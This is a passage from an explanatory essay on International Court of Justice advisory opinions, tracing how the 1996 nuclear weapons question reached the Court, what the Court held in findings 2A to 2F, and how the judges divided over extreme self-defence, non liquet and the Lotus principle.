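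In its May 2026 opinion upholding the right to strike, the Court relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of the "activities" that the convention lets unions organise, and on two human rights treaties that most of the convention's parties have also joined. It could not rely on agreement among the convention's parties, because several had contested the reading. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but questions the Court's reasoning.

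The answer was also narrow. The judges did not determine the content of the right or the conditions for using it. The workers had also wanted to ask whether the committee of experts had the authority to interpret the convention, but the Governing Body removed that question before voting, and the Court refused to restore it. The Court's formal conclusions did not address whether the opinion binds ILO members. According to UN Geneva, the Governing Body was due to consider the follow-up in November 2026. Its decision was not yet clear in early December.

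The dispute over "binding" may matter less than it seems, since the 1948 convention already binds the states that have ratified it. A clause that makes the Court's advisory opinions binding means those states can no longer argue that the Court has misread the convention.

### How far consent returns

By joining a treaty with one of these clauses, a state agrees in advance to obey an opinion, and it does not get to choose again when a dispute arises. Malaysia had consented 38 years before the magazine published its interview. A state may be able to opt out when it joins, as Romania did, and the 1988 drugs convention expressly allows this. Romania's reservation could keep an opinion from being decisive, but as *Mazilu* shows, the Court could still give one.

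Priess (2026), in *The Settlement of Inter-State Disputes through ICJ Advisory Opinions*, considers whether agreements of this kind show that the Charter and the Statute require consent to an opinion. The agreements can support either side. States would not need to declare an opinion decisive if it already was, which fits the Court's view that an ordinary advisory opinion imposes no obligation on an objecting state. But the clauses also show that the advisory procedure can settle a real dispute, and that states usually get consent first when they set out to use it that way.

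None of the main multilateral arms control treaties has a clause making an opinion decisive. The NPT has no provision on settling disputes. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, allow their organisations to request opinions if the General Assembly authorises it, but do not require anyone to accept them. The closest example is a 1959 agreement on the privileges of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It repeats the words of section 30, so a state that has accepted it without reservation could face a decisive opinion on whether an inspector is immune from arrest. Disputes over inspections go to arbitration under the agency's standard agreement with NPT members. States could put a stronger clause in a future treaty on weapons or AI. So far, though, they have accepted decisive opinions mainly on the treatment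 of officials and experts, where they have much less at stake than in the control of their weapons.

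## 1992 to 1996: how the nuclear weapons question reached the Court, and the objections to answering it

The nuclear-armed states had signed no clause that would make an advisory opinion on their weapons decisive, and they were unlikely to consent to a lawsuit about those weapons. Campaigners who wanted a ruling needed a UN body to request an ordinary advisory opinion, and it took them about eight years to get the General Assembly to request one.

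### The World Court Project

The campaign began in New Zealand, where Richard Falk, an American law professor, spoke in 1986 about nuclear weapons and international law. Harold Evans, a retired magistrate, then wrote a 100-page open letter urging the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand to sponsor a request for an advisory opinion. Australia rejected the idea. New Zealand considered it but decided against it in 1989, because its anti-nuclear laws had already strained relations with its allies and it did not want to challenge their defence policies alone. Kate Dewes and Robert Green, who both sat on the campaign's steering committee, tell this story in *The World Court Project* (1999).

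Evans had more success with three international groups, one of doctors, one of lawyers and one of peace campaigners. They launched the World Court Project in Geneva in May 1992. Their starting point was that treaties outlawed biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. They hoped the Court would find that the general law of war already outlawed nuclear weapons too.

Supporters also signed "Declarations of Public Conscience", and campaigners delivered nearly four million of these to the Court before the hearings, most of them from Japan. The campaigners wanted to give the judges evidence of public conscience because of the Martens clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899. Under that clause, people whom no treaty protects remain under the protection of custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

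The doctors first tried the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO). In 1992 they were too late to get on the agenda, so they spent a year visiting health ministers and got 22 states to sponsor the proposal. The British government saw no need for an opinion. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the UK Parliament, a minister argued that no treaty outlawed nuclear weapons and that the NPT recognised some states' possession of them. On 14 May 1993 the assembly voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40 with ten abstentions, to ask the Court for an opinion. The question was whether, in view of the effects on health and the environment, a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO's constitution.

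### Two attempts in the General Assembly

Western governments had objected that such a question belonged in the General Assembly, so the campaigners turned to the Assembly. Zimbabwe persuaded the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mostly developing states, to sponsor a broader request. It covered threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them, and so called nuclear deterrence into question. Indonesia introduced the draft for the movement on 9 November 1993, but ten days later the sponsors decided not to press it to a vote.

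They gave no reason, as Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan writes in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* (1996). According to Dewes and Green, the United States, the United Kingdom and France had sent delegations to non-aligned capitals and threatened those countries' trade and aid. In *Nuclear dinosaurs against World Court Project* (1994), the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor also blamed pressure from the three governments. Both accounts come from opponents of nuclear weapons, and neither identifies a country that received a threat. However, Malaysia's UN ambassador complained publicly to the Court in 1995 that "extremely heavy lobbying" by the nuclear powers explained many of the abstentions and votes against the request, and that the lobbying was still going on. Colombia and Guyana had withdrawn from the hearings the day before he spoke.

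Pressure was probably not the whole explanation. Benin, Malta and Morocco, all members of the movement, openly opposed the draft when it came back in 1994, and Benin argued that the question was essentially political. The campaigners also lobbied, sending faxes to the leaders of supportive states to thank them and urge them to hold firm. One Pacific diplomat had instructions to abstain until campaigners produced a letter in which the diplomat's prime minister promised support. The diplomat then voted for the draft and spoke in its favour.

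On 15 December 1994 the General Assembly adopted resolution 49/75 K, in which it asked the Court whether international law "in any circumstance permitted" states to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The vote was 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions. Four of the five permanent members of the Security Council voted no, and China did not vote. New Zealand and San Marino were the only Western states in favour. Later requests for advisory opinions drew fewer votes against.

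### Why the WHO could not ask

The Court heard the two requests together, and in July 1996 it turned down the WHO's by eleven votes to three. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court accepted that the WHO had authority to request opinions and that its question was a legal one, but held that the question fell outside the scope of the agency's activities.

The Court distinguished the effects of nuclear weapons from the legality of using them. The WHO may study the effects and help health services prepare for them. But an attack would do the same damage to health whether or not it was lawful, so in the Court's view its legality had no bearing on what the WHO needed to do.

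The World Health Assembly had tried to meet this point in its resolution by arguing that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, that prevention was therefore the only remedy, and that prevention required clarity about the law. The Court replied that the WHO could take only the preventive measures its constitution allowed. It also noted that the WHO's own expert group had written in 1987 that it was not for the group to outline the political steps that would remove the threat of nuclear war.

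This reasoning rested on the principle of speciality. States have general powers, but an international organisation has only the powers that states have given it for its particular purposes. The Court held that disarmament and the use of force were matters for the UN itself. If an agency could ask the Court about any weapon that affected its goals, the UN's food agency could ask about landmines because they make fields unusable.

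The article *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* faults the judges for paying too little attention to material facts. The WHO's constitution lets it propose treaties on health, and an agency considering one on nuclear weapons would want to know what the law already prohibited. But the Court's refusal to answer the WHO did the campaigners little harm, because by then the General Assembly had asked a wider question. The refusal may even have helped them, because the Court had assigned disarmament to the UN and could hardly then treat the General Assembly as the wrong body to ask about it.

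### The objections to the Assembly's question

The nuclear powers complained that the question was "vague and abstract" and did not concern any particular dispute. This was almost the reverse of Spain's complaint in 1975 that the Assembly's questions were too close to its dispute with Morocco. The consent objection was not among the main objections that the Court recorded.

The International Court of Justice replied that only a lawsuit needs a dispute, and that it had held since 1948 that it could advise on abstract questions. The United States raised a more specific objection in its *Written Statement of the Government of the United States of America* (1995), arguing that legality would depend on the weapon, the target and the danger to civilians in each case, and that "judicial speculation" about these would be inappropriate. The Court answered that it could apply the relevant rules without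 necessarily having to write "scenarios", study types of nuclear weapon or evaluate complex strategic and scientific information.

France told the Assembly that nobody could seriously believe the question was a legal one. Russia said that nuclear weapons differed from other weapons because they had a political function, to deter war. Britain added that the request might look like an attempt to pressure the Court while the WHO's question was pending. The Court, however, considered judging whether states' possible conduct was lawful "an essentially judicial task", whatever the politics or motives behind the request. Some objectors also made legal arguments. A British minister reported in Hansard (1995) that six European Union governments had asked the Court not to answer. Five of the six had also argued that international law did not prohibit nuclear weapons as such.

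The United States also argued that an opinion would give the Assembly "no practical assistance", and other governments observed that the Assembly had not explained what it wanted one for. The Court replied that the Assembly could decide for itself what was useful. The Court deferred more to the Assembly here than it had in *Western Sahara*, where it identified decisions that the Assembly still had to make. It could have identified a use for this opinion too, because the Assembly had declared in seven resolutions since 1961 that using nuclear weapons would violate the UN Charter, and it had an obvious interest in learning whether that was correct.

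Some states said that the Court would have to make law to answer the question. The Court agreed that it could not legislate but said that it would only be stating existing law, even if it sometimes had to specify the scope of a rule or "note its general trend". It pointed out that the objection assumed there were no relevant rules. Whether there were any was one of the things the Court had to find out, so it could hardly refuse to answer on that assumption. Several states also criticised the word "permitted" in the question, but the Court treated it as making no difference.

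Australia had a different reason for asking the Court not to answer. Its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, argued at the hearings that even possessing nuclear weapons was illegal, but Australia was afraid the judges might find them lawful, according to *30 Years Later* (2026), a retrospective by campaigners on the Peace and Health Blog. The campaigners say they had debated the same risk at length before they began.

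### The fear for disarmament talks

The United States warned that an opinion could undermine progress on disarmament. Germany's representative told the Court that it might "jeopardize" complex and sensitive negotiations. In the Assembly, France had pointed to the talks then under way on a nuclear test ban treaty. The judges accepted that their answer would become a factor in negotiations, but they had heard opposite predictions about its effect and saw no criteria for choosing between them.

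Events soon after the request do not support this fear. In May 1995, while the request was pending, the parties to the NPT extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, according to a United Nations account. The Assembly adopted the test ban treaty in September 1996, two months after the opinion. Nuclear powers had caused more direct trouble for the talks on that treaty. China carried out a nuclear test within days of the NPT's extension, and France announced a series of eight tests in June 1995.

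The test ban treaty has never come into force, and later disarmament talks achieved much less than the campaigners had hoped. Blaming the opinion for this would require evidence that it led some government to harden its position, and the governments that opposed the request had been wary of a ban on using nuclear weapons long before 1994. It is difficult to prove that the opinion helped, for similar reasons. The Court was probably right not to guess what effect its opinion would have. But if judges will not choose between diplomatic forecasts, a state can't stop an opinion by predicting that it will do harm, even if the prediction is a good one.

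### Judge Oda's dissent

The Court found no compelling reason to refuse and decided by thirteen votes to one to answer. Falk (1997), in *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, saw this as a sign of judicial independence because four permanent members of the Security Council had opposed the request. Falk was not neutral, since his lectures had helped to start the campaign.

Oda, the one judge who voted against answering, thought that the Assembly had not really asked a question. None of the sponsors expected to hear that nuclear weapons were lawful in every circumstance. In his view, they wanted the Court to endorse what they already believed, after years of failing to get a treaty against their use. He also complained that they had not defined "threat". Earlier resolutions referred to the "use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, but this one referred to their "threat or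 use", and some states might have thought that merely possessing them was a threat.

The majority refused to consider the political history of the request, but Oda thought it essential. He went through the debates and found that hardly any supporter had explained why the law needed clarifying in 1994. Fewer than half of the UN's members had voted for the resolution. There was no dispute or practical problem to resolve, and the nuclear powers had recently given assurances that they would not use the weapons against states that had none. Oda called the request "a caricature of the advisory procedure". He feared that if the Court answered general questions like this one, it would attract many more and might turn into a consultative or even legislative body.

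His point about practical need is the strongest, because the majority's only answer was to leave the matter to the Assembly. His claim that the sponsors were asking for a rubber stamp looks weaker in hindsight, since the Court did not give them the unconditional prohibition they wanted. The surge in requests he feared has not happened either. In the three decades after 1996, the Court received roughly one request every three years, and most concerned a particular territory, dispute or treaty.

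### The scenarios the Court did not write

Later in the same opinion, the Court said it lacked the information to settle the hardest part of the question, which was whether nuclear weapons could ever be used lawfully. Britain had given examples of nuclear attacks that might kill comparatively few civilians, such as a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The Court objected that no state defending such limited use had said precisely what circumstances would justify it, or whether it would tend to escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court therefore had no sufficient basis for deciding whether these states were right. It also lacked "sufficient elements" to conclude that every use would be unlawful.

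A court judging a nuclear strike on a warship would need to know how powerful the weapon was, where the fallout would go and how the enemy was likely to respond. The Court had said it would not necessarily have to evaluate technical and strategic information of this kind. Most of the first-hand evidence it heard was about past explosions. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described the bombing of their cities, and Lijon Eknilang of the Marshall Islands described her seven miscarriages and the severe birth defects on her atoll after American tests. Because this testimony was about the effects of large explosions on people on land, it was of little help in assessing a small one at sea.

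In the Court's defence, it had warned that agreeing to answer did not mean it could answer completely, and the governments with the best information had reasons to keep it secret. Still, the judges had ways to learn more. They put written questions to the participants, and the Statute allows the Court to commission experts, who could have estimated blast and fallout, though probably not the risk of escalation. More facts would not have removed every difficulty, because the Court also attributed its uncertainty to the state of the law.

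The judges could have given conditional answers without predicting any particular war, for example by saying whether a state may attack a lawful target with a weapon whose fallout is expected to reach a neutral city. This would have fitted the American argument that legality depends on how a weapon is used. Falk noted that the Court gave no concrete examples of when self-defence might justify nuclear weapons, and suggested that it was being discreet or doubted its competence on strategic questions. Judge Koroma was more critical, arguing in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996) that once the Court had found no compelling reason to refuse, it should have decided the question it was asked.

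## July 1996: what the Court held on nuclear weapons and what it left undecided

On 8 July 1996 the Court told the Assembly that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but that it could not decide whether a state might lawfully resort to them when its survival was at stake. The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the President broke the tie with his casting vote, which no President had done before in advisory proceedings.

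The International Court of Justice answered in six findings, which lawyers call 2A to 2F after their place in the opinion's last paragraph.

| Finding | Substance | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2A | No treaty or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2B | No treaty or custom bans nuclear weapons "as such" comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
| 2C | A nuclear threat or use is unlawful if it breaches the UN Charter's ban on force and fails the Charter's conditions for self-defence | Unanimous |
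| 2D | Any nuclear threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with specific undertakings on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| 2E | Nuclear threat or use would generally break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence | 7 to 7, casting vote |
| 2F | States must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion | Unanimous |

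### Human rights and the environment

States that wanted nuclear weapons prohibited made several arguments. Some relied on the right to life, citing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty that forbids "arbitrary" killing. Other states replied that its drafters had peacetime in mind. The Court held that the right continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict, which is more specialised, determines which killings in battle are arbitrary. The treaty could therefore prohibit the use of nuclear weapons only if the law of armed conflict already did.

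The Court also did not accept the argument that using nuclear weapons is necessarily genocide. Supporters reasoned that anyone who fires a weapon with such well-known effects must intend to destroy the people it hits. The Court replied that genocide requires intent directed at a group as such, and that it could find that intent only from the circumstances of a particular case.

The Court confirmed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control. This duty became central to its 2025 opinion on climate change. But the judges did not believe that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. Instead, a state must weigh environmental damage when it decides how much force is necessary and proportionate. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the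 law of war, sets a stricter rule, forbidding widespread, long-term and severe damage to nature. It binds only the states that have joined it, and some governments told the Court that they were not bound or had reserved their position.

That left two bodies of law. The Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, and the law of armed conflict, which includes humanitarian law, governs how it may fight. Lawyers keep the two apart, so a state can have a good reason to go to war and still fight illegally.

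### Force, threats and deterrence

Article 2 of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. Neither article mentions any weapon. Customary international law also requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate. Higgins (1996) explained in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* that a proportionate response is limited to what will repel the attack and does not have to resemble it.

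Some states argued that nuclear self-defence could never be proportionate because a nuclear exchange would probably escalate. The Court declined to measure that risk and left states to bear it in mind. It concluded in paragraph 42 that proportionality might not rule out nuclear self-defence in every case. The same paragraph adds that force that is proportionate as self-defence must also meet the requirements of humanitarian law, a condition that is hard to reconcile with the end of the opinion.

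The Court held that a threat to use force is illegal if the use itself would be, and no state at the hearings disagreed. Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an illegal threat, because deterrence works only if other governments believe that a state would use them. The judges answered that whether possession is an illegal threat depends on the use the state has in mind. They refused to rule on deterrence as a policy. They also left aside a state's use of nuclear weapons on its own territory, which no one had argued about.

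*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1996) describes a threat that the Court's American vice-president considered plainly lawful. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, US Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had loaded biological agents into roughly 200 warheads and bombs but did not use them. Iraqi officials later told the UN's chief weapons investigator, Rolf Ekeus, that they had expected nuclear retaliation. Baker wrote that he had deliberately left that impression, although President Bush had already decided against a nuclear response.

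Whether the threat worked is uncertain. Schwebel quoted Ekeus's warning that Iraq had reasons to offer the threat as an excuse for losing the war. Under the Court's test, even a successful threat is lawful only if the threatened strike would have been lawful. Schwebel thought it would have been, as a proportionate reprisal for an illegal gas or germ attack. The Court said almost nothing about reprisals in wartime, except that any right to them would also be subject to proportionality.

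### No specific ban in treaties or custom

The judges next looked for a rule specifically against nuclear weapons. They noted that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them and that no weapon needs prior permission. Finding 2A, that nothing authorises nuclear weapons, is therefore true but unimportant.

The oldest rule that might have outlawed nuclear weapons was the ban on poison, in the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* argued that radiation is a poison and that the ban on poison is one of the oldest rules of war. The majority replied that states had always applied these treaties to weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate; a nuclear weapon also kills by blast and heat.

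In 1996 no treaty banned nuclear weapons in the way that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons. (States adopted such a treaty in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.) Existing treaties placed only partial limits on acquiring, stationing and testing nuclear weapons. Under protocols to two regional treaties, for Latin America and the South Pacific, nuclear powers promised not to use the weapons against the treaties' members. In 1995 all five recognised nuclear powers made a similar promise to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But most of these promises had exceptions. The 1995 promises, apart from China's, did not protect a state that carried out an attack in alliance with a nuclear-armed one. Neither the members of the regional treaties nor the Security Council objected to the exceptions. The Court therefore saw the treaties as "foreshadowing"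 a general prohibition but not as amounting to one.

A customary ban would require both state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents of the weapons took this as evidence that states believed their use to be illegal. The nuclear powers said that the circumstances that might justify their use had fortunately not arisen. Because states were so divided over what this practice meant, the Court could not find that *opinio juris* existed.

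The Court also could not find that the General Assembly's resolutions against nuclear weapons showed a shared belief that using them was illegal, because many states had voted against the resolutions or abstained. The first, in 1961, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. The judges also noted that it derived the illegality of nuclear weapons from general rules of war, which the Assembly would not have needed to do if it had known of a specific rule. The Court saw a "nascent *opinio juris*" against the weapons, but thought that many states' continued reliance on deterrence was keeping a rule from emerging.

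The judges disagreed about how much deterrence should count. Schwebel stressed that the five permanent members of the Security Council had practised it for some fifty years with the support of their allies. He claimed only that this prevented a belief that using the weapons was illegal from becoming law, not that it created a legal right to use them. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the individual opinions, Judge Shi of China replied that deterrence is a policy with no legal value. He added that the states that rely on it are a small part of the international community, and that giving them extra weight because they are powerful would violate the equality of states. Judge Ferrari Bravo of Italy thought that a prohibition had begun to form with the General Assembly's first resolution, in 1946, and that the Cold War had stopped its development.

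Schwebel has the better argument on finding 2B. A prohibition is hard to call a general practice accepted as law when the states that own the weapons, and the allies they protect, have consistently rejected it. Shi's objection is stronger against the claim that deterrence proves nuclear war can be lawful.

Three judges voted against 2B. One, Shahabuddeen, wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* that he could accept 2B if it was read literally, because of the words "as such", but he thought it suggested there was no prohibition of any kind. A weapon that no treaty names can still be illegal if nobody can use it without breaking the general rules of war, which the Court had not yet applied.

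### Applying the law of war

The Court identified two cardinal principles of humanitarian law. The first protects civilians and rules out indiscriminate weapons. The second prohibits causing soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning more harm than a legitimate military aim requires. The Court called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" and held that they apply to all weapons, including those invented after the rules. It also held that the law of neutrality, which protects countries outside the war, applies, but it did not say what that law requires.

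Guillaume (1996), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume*, complained that his colleagues had left out the rules on collateral damage. An army may attack a military target even if it expects some civilians to die, but not if their deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule and the one on unnecessary suffering both require weighing harm against military advantage. Guillaume argued that the only absolute ban is on "blind" weapons, which cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, and that nuclear weapons do not necessarily belong in that category.

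The majority did not make these comparisons. They said that using nuclear weapons "seems scarcely reconcilable" with the rules, but that they lacked the information to conclude that every use would be unlawful or that small, "clean" strikes would be lawful.

Higgins thought the opinion's main failure was that the Court listed the rules and then announced a result without showing how one led to the other. She began the missing analysis herself. However terrible the suffering, whether it is "unnecessary" depends on the military need, which helps explain why states agreed to ban expanding bullets while the legality of napalm and flamethrowers remained disputed. She thought only the most extreme need, such as preventing the obliteration of a state or a people, could balance the suffering usually associated with nuclear weapons. Large civilian losses would likewise be acceptable only if the military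 advantage concerned a state's survival or the avoidance of vast suffering among its own population, and if no other means of destroying the target were available. She would also have held a particular nuclear weapon unlawful if it could not be aimed at a military objective alone.

In paragraph 96 the Court considered the practice of deterrence and every state's "fundamental right" to survival. In paragraph 97 it said it could not definitively conclude whether a state's use of nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence.

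### The wording of finding 2E

Finding 2E has two sentences, joined by "However". In the first, the Court states that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. The Court did not explain "generally", and Higgins asked what it meant. It might refer to most occasions or to most types of nuclear weapon. It might also mean that a state using nuclear weapons can comply with humanitarian law only in exceptional cases, or hint that extreme self-defence could itself make a strike compatible with that law.

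In the second sentence, the Court says it "cannot conclude definitively" whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State" is at stake. It attributes this uncertainty to the current state of international law and the facts at its disposal. The uncertainty does not extend to wars of conquest, or to defending oil supplies or a distant base. But the Court does not define survival, which could mean the physical existence of a population or only the independence of its government.

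Finding 2E also differs in wording from paragraph 97, where the Court considered a state whose own survival was at stake. The finding refers to the survival of "a State", which could include an ally. It is unclear whether the judges intended the change, but the change matters to any country that relies on another's nuclear weapons. Judge Fleischhauer of Germany, who voted for 2E, expressly included collective defence in the exception he wanted.

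### How the judges divided

In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) was pleased that the vote on 2E had not split along geographical lines. The Russian and Chinese judges voted for it. The American, British and French judges voted against it, as did the judges from Guyana, Japan, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, who otherwise agreed with them on little about this question.

Weeramantry, from Sri Lanka, considered nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances. He examined their effects in detail, from cancers and genetic damage to nuclear winter, and argued that the same war cannot have one set of rules for conventional weapons and another for nuclear ones. He also argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation the system belongs to, and wrote that such a rule might suit a suicide club. This last argument is powerful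 against all-out nuclear war, but its force against the use of a single small weapon depends on the risk of escalation, which the Court had said it could not assess.

Koroma, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, agreed with the first half of 2E except for the word "generally". He found the existing law "sufficiently clear and precise" for a definite answer. He objected that the Court had answered about the survival of states when the Assembly had asked about weapons, and had left the governments most likely to use the weapons to judge their own cases. Shahabuddeen also saw no deficiency in the law or the facts that prevented an answer. He too accepted the first half without "generally", but the judges could not vote on the halves separately.

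Schwebel and Guillaume opposed 2E from the opposite position. Schwebel called the first half imprecise but "not unreasonable", and the second "astounding". He thought the legality of a nuclear strike depended on the facts, and that some strikes could be lawful. Guillaume wanted the Court to say openly that states may rely on deterrence to defend their vital interests. He believed the Court had recognised this implicitly, so he labelled his opinion "separate" rather than dissenting, even though he voted against 2E.

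Higgins thought humanitarian law sets rules for how states behave and does not provide "generalized" verdicts on a class of weapons, unless no weapon in that class could ever comply. She asked for neither a total ban nor a declaration that nuclear self-defence is lawful. Judge Oda of Japan, who had voted against answering the Assembly at all, thought 2E's equivocations proved him right.

The judges therefore agreed more than the tied vote suggests. Ten accepted that nuclear use is at least generally unlawful: the seven who voted for 2E, plus Weeramantry, Koroma and Shahabuddeen. Schwebel, who grudgingly approved, makes eleven. Guillaume would make twelve, since he would have held nuclear use compatible with the law of war only in certain extreme cases. Only Higgins and Oda clearly fell outside this group, and even Higgins saw "very limited prospects" of a state being able to comply with humanitarian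 law when using nuclear weapons.

At most seven judges supported the second half, and several of them were uneasy about it. Fleischhauer thought the Court should have gone further and accepted nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state facing destruction. Judge Ranjeva of Madagascar saw no exception for extreme self-defence and hoped that no court would ever have to decide such a case. Judge Herczegh of Hungary also voted for 2E, but IPPNW (2023), the physicians' organisation that helped to launch the World Court Project, quotes him as writing that humanitarian law categorically forbids nuclear weapons.

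In *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, Falk called the narrowness of the majority misleading. By his count, three of the six judges who dissented did so because they wanted a categorical prohibition. If the judges had voted on the two sentences separately, the first would probably have passed easily and the second might have failed.

### A gap in the law or a lack of facts

Lawyers call a court's finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". Higgins and Schwebel both read the second half of 2E as a *non liquet* and thought the Court should not have made such a finding.

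Schwebel relied on the drafting history of the Permanent Court's Statute. The lawyers who drafted it in 1920 worried that judges might find no applicable treaty or custom, so they added a further source of law, the general principles that nations recognise, to keep judges out of what the drafting committee's president called "the blind alley of *non liquet*". The present Court's Statute keeps that provision. Higgins noted that the Court had sometimes declined to decide a case because of a procedural defect or because a decision would have been improper, but never because the law was deficient. She argued that if two rules conflict, a judge's job is to say which prevails and why.

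Judge Vereshchetin of Russia gave the clearest defence of leaving the question undecided. He argued that the Court had no lawsuit to resolve in advisory proceedings. The Assembly had asked it to state the law, and if the law is inconclusive, an accurate statement of it will be too. The judges, in his view, should not fill the gap themselves. Bedjaoui agreed, describing a legal system in transition, in which the old rule had lapsed and nothing had yet replaced it.

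A judge who says *non liquet* in a lawsuit leaves two parties without a decision, but the Assembly could still learn something from an advisory opinion that admitted uncertainty. The Court may even have prepared for this outcome when it agreed to answer, since it described its task as ascertaining the "existence or otherwise" of applicable rules. Falk still thought the result gave strong, though partial and ambiguous, support to those who doubt that nuclear weapons are legal.

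But Vereshchetin's defence works only if the law was inconclusive. Higgins thought it inconsistent of the Court to deny at the start that it would have to make law and then cite the state of the law at the end as its reason for not deciding. She also pointed out that the rules on self-defence and humanitarian law are among the most developed in international law. Courts normally have to work out what broad principles require.

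The Court may have left the question undecided only because it lacked facts about precision and escalation, which better evidence might one day supply. This reading does the least damage to the law because it leaves the rules intact. It fits paragraphs 94 and 95 well but cannot explain all of 2E, where the Court also gave "the current state of international law" as a reason. Higgins took that phrase as proof that the Court had found a gap in the law too.

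### The *Lotus* principle

If the law gives no answer, a state may claim that it is free to act, on the ground that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Lawyers call this the *Lotus* principle, after a case about the French steamer *Lotus*, which collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926. Turkey prosecuted a French officer, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court found no rule forbidding the prosecution and let it stand, reasoning that it could not presume restrictions on a state's independence.

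Guillaume applied it to 2E. He argued that international law comes from the consent of states, so where it provides no guide they "remain free to act as they intend". The Court had itself accepted that weapons are illegal only if something prohibits them. He also cited a Tokyo court that in 1963 had called a new weapon legal until international law prohibits it. (The same court nevertheless held that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been unlawful.) Guillaume concluded from these arguments that a state may threaten or use nuclear weapons when its survival is at stake.

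His second argument does not depend on a gap in the law. No legal system, he wrote, can deprive its subjects of the right to defend their existence, so a state defending its existence has a kind of "absolute defence", like those in criminal law. That sounds more like an excuse for breaking a rule than a freedom that exists because there is no rule. An excuse might spare a government from blame after it had used nuclear weapons, but it would not show that deterrence is lawful beforehand.

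Bedjaoui had foreseen the *Lotus* argument and wrote much of his declaration to prevent it. He argued that the 1927 judgment belonged to a time when international law did little more than let sovereign states coexist. He added that the Permanent Court had allowed Turkey to act because it found no reason to forbid it, whereas the Court in 1996 neither allowed nor forbade the use of nuclear weapons. Bedjaoui insisted that the Court was not "leaving the door ajar" to their legality.

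Bedjaoui's explanation deserves some weight because his vote decided the matter, but his declaration does not bind the other six judges. The opinion itself provides a better objection to Guillaume. The *Lotus* principle applies only where there are no rules, and every judge, including Guillaume, supported finding 2D, that humanitarian law applies to any threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court had also set the *Lotus* debate aside near the start of its reasoning, because the nuclear powers that appeared before it accepted, or did not dispute, that humanitarian law limited their freedom.

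### Paragraph 42 against paragraph 97

Some judges drew the opposite conclusion from 2E. Ranjeva argued that the law of armed conflict applies equally to aggressor and victim, so a strike that breaks it is illegal even if the state's survival is at stake. Bedjaoui likewise wrote that extreme self-defence cannot release a state from "intransgressible" rules. On this reading, 2E contains no exception, although the Court did not say so.

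Paragraph 42 supports them, because it makes self-defence lawful only if it meets both the Charter's conditions and those of humanitarian law. A nuclear strike that meets both should be lawful, unless the state has promised in a treaty not to carry it out. A strike that fails either test should be unlawful, whatever the danger to the state. The law would then have an answer for every strike, so it is hard to see which strikes paragraph 97 could be about.

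The Court may not have known whether any nuclear strike could pass the humanitarian test, which would be consistent with paragraph 42. Or it may have thought that a threat to a state's survival affects the test itself, by increasing the military advantage that a commander may weigh against suffering and civilian deaths. Higgins and Guillaume both allowed for this second reading. However, it would give looser rules to the more desperate side in a war, and both sides may believe that they are fighting for survival. It also could not justify an attack aimed at civilians, which the law forbids absolutely.

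The remaining possibility is that a state's survival might override humanitarian law. This contradicts paragraph 42, and Higgins noted that even the nuclear powers had not claimed it. They had argued that their weapons could comply with the law of war.

The Court asked readers to read each part of its reasoning in light of the others, which favours an interpretation without a contradiction. But it introduced a state's right to survival separately, after it had finished with humanitarian law, and two judges in the majority described a genuine conflict. Fleischhauer thought self-defence and humanitarian law had equal rank. Bedjaoui wrote of a "head-on collision" between fundamental principles, a few lines after saying self-defence could not excuse a breach. The contradiction is probably real, and it may have allowed seven judges with different views to vote for the same text.

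### A worked example: warships at sea

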